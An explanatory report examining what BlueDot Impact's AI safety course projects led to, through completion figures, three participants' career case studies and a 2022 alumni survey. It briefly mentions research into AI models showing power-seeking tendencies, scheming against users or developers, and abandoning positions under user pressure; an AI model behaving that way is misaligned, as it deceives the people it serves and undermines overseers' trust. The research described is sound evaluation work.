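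This assessment is believable, partly because Jones had little reason to understate the benefits of his own course. It also fits the trial, in which research quality averaged about 3 out of 5. But he based it mainly on the finished projects and describes no test of participants' judgement at the start, so "poor" is his impression. He had much less evidence about the half of participants who never submitted a project.

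### Courses without published figures

BlueDot does not appear to have published submission or quality rates for the October 2024 alignment course, any of its governance courses, or the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. For the April 2024 governance course, Jones said only that an initial analysis seemed to show better follow-through when cohorts stayed together. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists the year's blog posts up to late April, includes roughly a dozen titles that look like participants' projects but no review of how many people finished. Calculating a completion rate would also require the number of people who started.

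If BlueDot publishes a completion rate for the Sprint, it will probably be much higher than the 50% from June 2024. That figure appears to include at least some people who stopped attending before the project phase, whereas people apply to the Sprint specifically to do a project. A fairer comparison would be the rate of roughly 75% among those who reached the project phase in June.

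## What project authors did next

BlueDot tracks submissions and their quality partly because its real aim, graduates who help make AI safer, is hard to measure. Jones wrote that even with perfect information about graduates' work and BlueDot's contribution to it, results would be slow to appear because people often need more training before they can have much impact.

Dates and public biographies usually show whether a project author went on to work in AI safety and whether they stayed with the subject of their project. They can't show whether the project caused either outcome, because that depends on what the person would have done without it.

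### Simon Mylius and the AI Incident Tracker

Mylius is a chartered engineer who spent 13 years working on safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Simon Mylius*. He was a runner-up for the strategy prize in the March 2024 alignment course with a project that used a method from engineering.

Root cause analysis starts from an accident and works back to the underlying fault. If a machine overheated because its fan stopped, and the fan stopped because nobody had scheduled its replacement, the underlying fault is the missing schedule. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed using language models to infer possible causes from reports of AI incidents, and demonstrated how this might work. Causes collected from many incidents could then help people decide which precautions to prioritize.

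Ten months later, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described a tool that sorts incidents by type and severity. He had run it on the whole of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. For each incident, the tool makes two calls to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models:

1. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and classifies the risk, using a scheme from MIT with seven domains and 23 subdomains. It also records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.
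2. In the second call, the model rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. It receives only structured information about the harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to mistakes.

A drawback of the separation is that the second call can't rate a harm the first one missed. But the model writes a short justification for every decision, so a person can look into a suspicious result.

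Mylius estimated from spot checks that around 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In some cases the disagreement was much wider, sometimes because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. He advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative until he had done a further study. Two people rating the same reports would sometimes disagree too, so part of the 20% may reflect the difficulty of the task. Random errors would largely cancel out in an average, but a consistent tendency to overrate harm would raise it.

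The tool and the course project share the idea of using a language model to turn many incident reports into comparable data. But the tool has the easier task of recording who or what was responsible for a harm, and doesn't trace the harm back to an underlying cause like the missing replacement schedule. Narrowing the task was probably sensible, because news reports often describe what an AI system did without explaining what went wrong inside the company that built it.

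Mylius had meanwhile taken part in two other programmes. He co-wrote *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) under a governance taskforce run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact. The paper is about how confident anyone can be in a structured argument that an AI system is safe. He then held the 2025 Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. MIT FutureTech's page *Simon Mylius* lists his subject during the fellowship as Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another.

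After the fellowship, Simon Mylius went on to lead the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, which grew out of his tool, according to his profile as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. He also founded Arcola AI, a company that aims to spot emerging harms using several sources of data, and was technical lead of a project looking for early signs of AI systems scheming against their users or developers.

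Mylius's later work clearly continued the subject of his course project, but the evidence that the project led to it is much weaker. When the Future of Life Institute asked why he cared about AI risk, he pointed to his engineering career and to proven safety methods that AI developers mostly don't use. He listed incident investigation among them, so he might well have brought it to AI without BlueDot. None of these biographies includes the course, though people often leave short courses out of a biography. The project may have given him the idea of using language models on incident reports, or a piece of work to show the later programmes, but he doesn't mention either in his accounts of the tool or of his career.

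### Sunishchal Dev and tests written by AI

Dev's project, one of the top submissions in the same round, examined the multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test whether an AI model has dangerous tendencies. Language models can write these questions quickly, but *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking?* (Dev, 2024) reports problems with the structure, formatting and accuracy of the questions they write. Model-written questions also differed in style from those written by people, and models answered the two kinds differently. Dev worried that a company might release an unsafe model because a faulty test had made it look safe. He proposed some basic quality checks and a plan for further research.

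He pursued the subject that summer at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. His mentor was Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. MATS took about 400 hours over ten weeks, compared with a minimum of sixteen hours for the course project.

The result was *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a research post published in October 2024. Dev's team examined 24,500 questions from Anthropic in 16 categories, such as the desire for power or wealth. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. A model should score about the same on both kinds if they measure the same tendency equally well, but the average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, two older commercial models. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the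 power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

That last comparison may not hold, because the team also found that some categories of model-written questions, including power-seeking, had a completely reversed answer key. If the 88% came from the uncorrected key, the real figure would be 12%. The gap would be 13 points rather than 63, and the human-written questions would have produced more power-seeking answers than the model-written ones.

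Other faults were easier to see. Some answers contained hints about which one to pick, some entries had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. But when the team had another language model grade each question from 1 to 10, the human-written ones averaged 7.2 and the model-written ones 8.1. Dev's course project had treated human-written questions as the "gold standard", and the team dropped that assumption.

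The team then wrote new questions with a more capable model, better examples and more varied instructions. This narrowed the gap between human- and model-written questions to two or three points, but only when they gave the model topics taken from the human-written set. They left those topics out of the final version to keep the questions varied. The new questions averaged 8.1 for quality, the same as Anthropic's, and the average rose to 8.5 only because the team discarded every question that scored below 7.

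The team checked for brittle questions by telling a model to answer in the best possible way and then in the worst. If its answers to a question hardly changed, that question couldn't be used to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The new questions did better in most categories.

The team also tried to measure variety. They converted each question into a list of *d* numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how much of the variation among the questions lay along each of *d* independent directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share along direction *i*, the score is:

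diversity = −(1 / log *d*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The score is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along only one. On average, the new questions scored about 1% lower than Anthropic's, and 2.9% higher on a separate measure of how widely the questions were spread. Both differences are small, and the team said it wasn't confident that these were good measures.

### Whether the project got Dev into MATS

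Dev's project is unlikely to have won him his place at MATS, because he could hardly have finished it before applying. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the extended application deadline as 7 April 2024. The BlueDot course had seven weekly learning sessions before the projects, so even if it began on 1 March, the project phase can't have started before the second half of April.

Dev might have started the work earlier, or discussed it at a later stage of selection. It isn't clear whether MATS accepted him before he submitted the project to BlueDot. MATS began on 17 June, so he was already in the programme when the project appeared on BlueDot's website on 4 July. He may even have chosen the course project to prepare for the programme.

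Sunishchal Dev also had relevant experience. According to his MATS biography, he entered AI safety through METR's Task Bounty programme, in which outsiders contributed tasks for testing AI models. Before that, he worked for nearly a decade as a data scientist, machine learning engineer and management consultant.

After MATS, Dev was a teaching assistant at ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, and then joined the research organisation RAND. His work there included biological capability tests and ways to make evaluations that use language models more reliable, which is close to the subject of his course project. According to his MATS mentor profile, he now works at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he tests models before their release, and he also mentors MATS fellows.

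Dev's course project probably gave him a head start on his MATS research, because the two were so close in subject. It is harder to credit the course with his career, since he had already entered the field and applied to MATS.

### A Sprint project that became a paper

Allen Lu's project from the January 2026 Sprint became a research paper, *MANTA*, within about four months. Lu set out to test how AI models reason about animal welfare when a user keeps arguing with them. Most earlier tests scored a single answer to a single question. In one trial conversation, a fire had killed 10,000 fictional animals on a ranch. The model said the animals had suffered the most harm, and the user replied that the owner's livelihood was what really mattered.

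The first runs exposed two problems. The automatic scorer marked a model down for arguing in favour of animals, because it counted any engagement with the question as giving in. Follow-up questions written in advance didn't fit the model's last reply, so Lu had a second model write them during the conversation. A couple of months into the work, the scoring was still unfinished and Lu's next target was 20 good scenarios.

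By May, *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 1,088 scenarios and results for seven models. Lu was one of its eight authors. Each conversation begins with an ordinary request that affects an animal but doesn't mention its welfare, such as which anti-bark collar to buy. The user then asks about welfare directly and presses the model to change its mind for three more turns, for example by appealing to tradition or cost. The team fixed the type, order and strength of these arguments in advance so that it could compare models fairly. This partly reversed Lu's earlier move towards improvised follow-ups.

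Four of the seven models ranked differently for keeping to their position than for noticing the animal's welfare. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked fifth for noticing the animal's welfare and last for keeping to its position.

Scoring was still the weak point. Three experts rated 40 of the conversations, and their scores for the turns under pressure had a correlation of only 0.47 with the automatic scores (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). The experts agreed even less with one another, at 0.21 on average. The automatic scores were also 0.27 points higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of models based on the automatic scores is therefore provisional.

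*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), a paper by other researchers that tests whether AI agents consider animals when acting on a user's behalf, lists the benchmark among earlier work. The field is small, and Jasmine Brazilek, who co-wrote the MANTA paper, also co-wrote two of the other benchmarks on that list.

MANTA has the closest link between project and paper of the three cases, since the two share a name, a question and an author. But Lu began the project in December 2025, a month before joining the Sprint, so it can't have originated in the course. Lu also discussed the work in 45 arranged meetings around two conferences, then took it to SPAR, a part-time research programme where newcomers work with mentors. Both Lu and Isabella Luong, the paper's first author, list SPAR as their affiliation.

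The Sprint may still have helped. Lu had a background in software engineering and animal ethics but had never built an evaluation from scratch, and the Sprint offered expert advice and a deadline just as the scorer and the follow-up questions needed rebuilding. Without it, the paper might have come out later or been worse, or it might have been much the same.

### Founders, jobs and funding

BlueDot Impact tells applicants on the Sprint's web page that past graduates have found "co-founders, collaborators, roles, and funding through their projects", but doesn't name any of those graduates there. It also lists employers of its alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND. The list covers all its courses and doesn't separate people who completed a project from those who didn't.

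In its description of the Technical AI Safety course, BlueDot Impact adds that "several projects and organizations have roots in our courses", again without naming them. BlueDot certainly hoped for this, since it offered a prize in March 2024 for projects that planned a new organisation. "Roots" could mean that an organisation began as a course project, which would be evidence of the projects' influence, but it could also mean only that the founders met in a discussion group or that one of them had taken a course years before.

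BlueDot names some of the people and groups it has funded. Landes reports grants of $4,800 to AI Safety Poland to organise meetups and $8,000 to Zac Saber to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. He presents these as successful grants, not as continuations of course projects. Such grants also make it harder to tell how much a course project contributed to what came next. If a participant completes a project, receives several thousand dollars and then founds a company, the money may have mattered more than the project.

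Success stories are a poor guide to the usual outcome. Mylius, Dev and Lu all did well in BlueDot's judging, and their later work is easy to find because they kept publishing. People who abandon a project rarely write about it, and someone who decides after four weeks that research isn't for them may return to their old job. That could be a good outcome for the participant, who found out quickly, but it would look like a failure if success were measured by how many participants went into research.

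A project can also be useful without follow-up work. BlueDot Impact also rated Ivan Wiryadi's project from the January 2026 Sprint as outstanding. Wiryadi tested existing probes for detecting high-stakes conversations on text translated into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training. On one model, their average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Someone who wants to use such probes in Indonesia can already use that result.

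### The survey of the 2022 course

BlueDot's broadest evidence about careers comes from the alignment course that its founders ran in 2022. They accepted 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety, judging by their applications. In early 2024 BlueDot looked for these people's later work on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey. It counted 123 who were working roughly full-time on AI safety by then.

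BlueDot gives the 123 people as 37% of the course, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. It also calls them graduates, but the 342 includes everyone it accepted, and BlueDot admits it didn't know at the time who was attending the sessions. Some of the 123 may have done little of the course.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot credits the course with the change of direction for "most of the 20" in its detailed account, but for all of them in its conclusion.

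Estimating 20 was more careful than claiming all 105, because BlueDot compared people's original plans with what they did and what they said in the survey. But BlueDot had no comparison group. Interest in AI and the number of AI safety jobs both grew enormously between 2022 and 2024, and some people without a plan in January 2022 would have entered the field anyway. Following up the 108 applicants BlueDot turned down that year would have given at least a rough idea of how many. Those applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect.

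The survey can't measure the effect of projects because BlueDot didn't report separate results for people who completed one. Any effect is mixed with those of the readings, the discussions and the contacts people made. The 2022 project was also much looser than the one BlueDot set in 2024.

Even separate results for participants who did and didn't finish a project wouldn't show whether the project helped them find a job in the field. Those who finish tend to have more time and motivation, which would help them find one anyway. Dev and Lu, for example, were both already working towards the next step when the project phase began.

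BlueDot could avoid this problem with a lottery. If more qualified people apply to the Sprint than BlueDot can take, it could choose among them at random and, a year later, compare those who got a place with those who didn't. Suppose 20% of those without a place would be working in AI safety after a year, and the Sprint raised that to 30%. BlueDot would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

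A smaller study could look at earlier steps, such as whether people publish further research or apply to a fellowship. BlueDot could also ask every applicant what they expect to be doing in a year if they don't get a place. Such forecasts are unreliable, but they would at least identify those who, like Lu, had started before the course.
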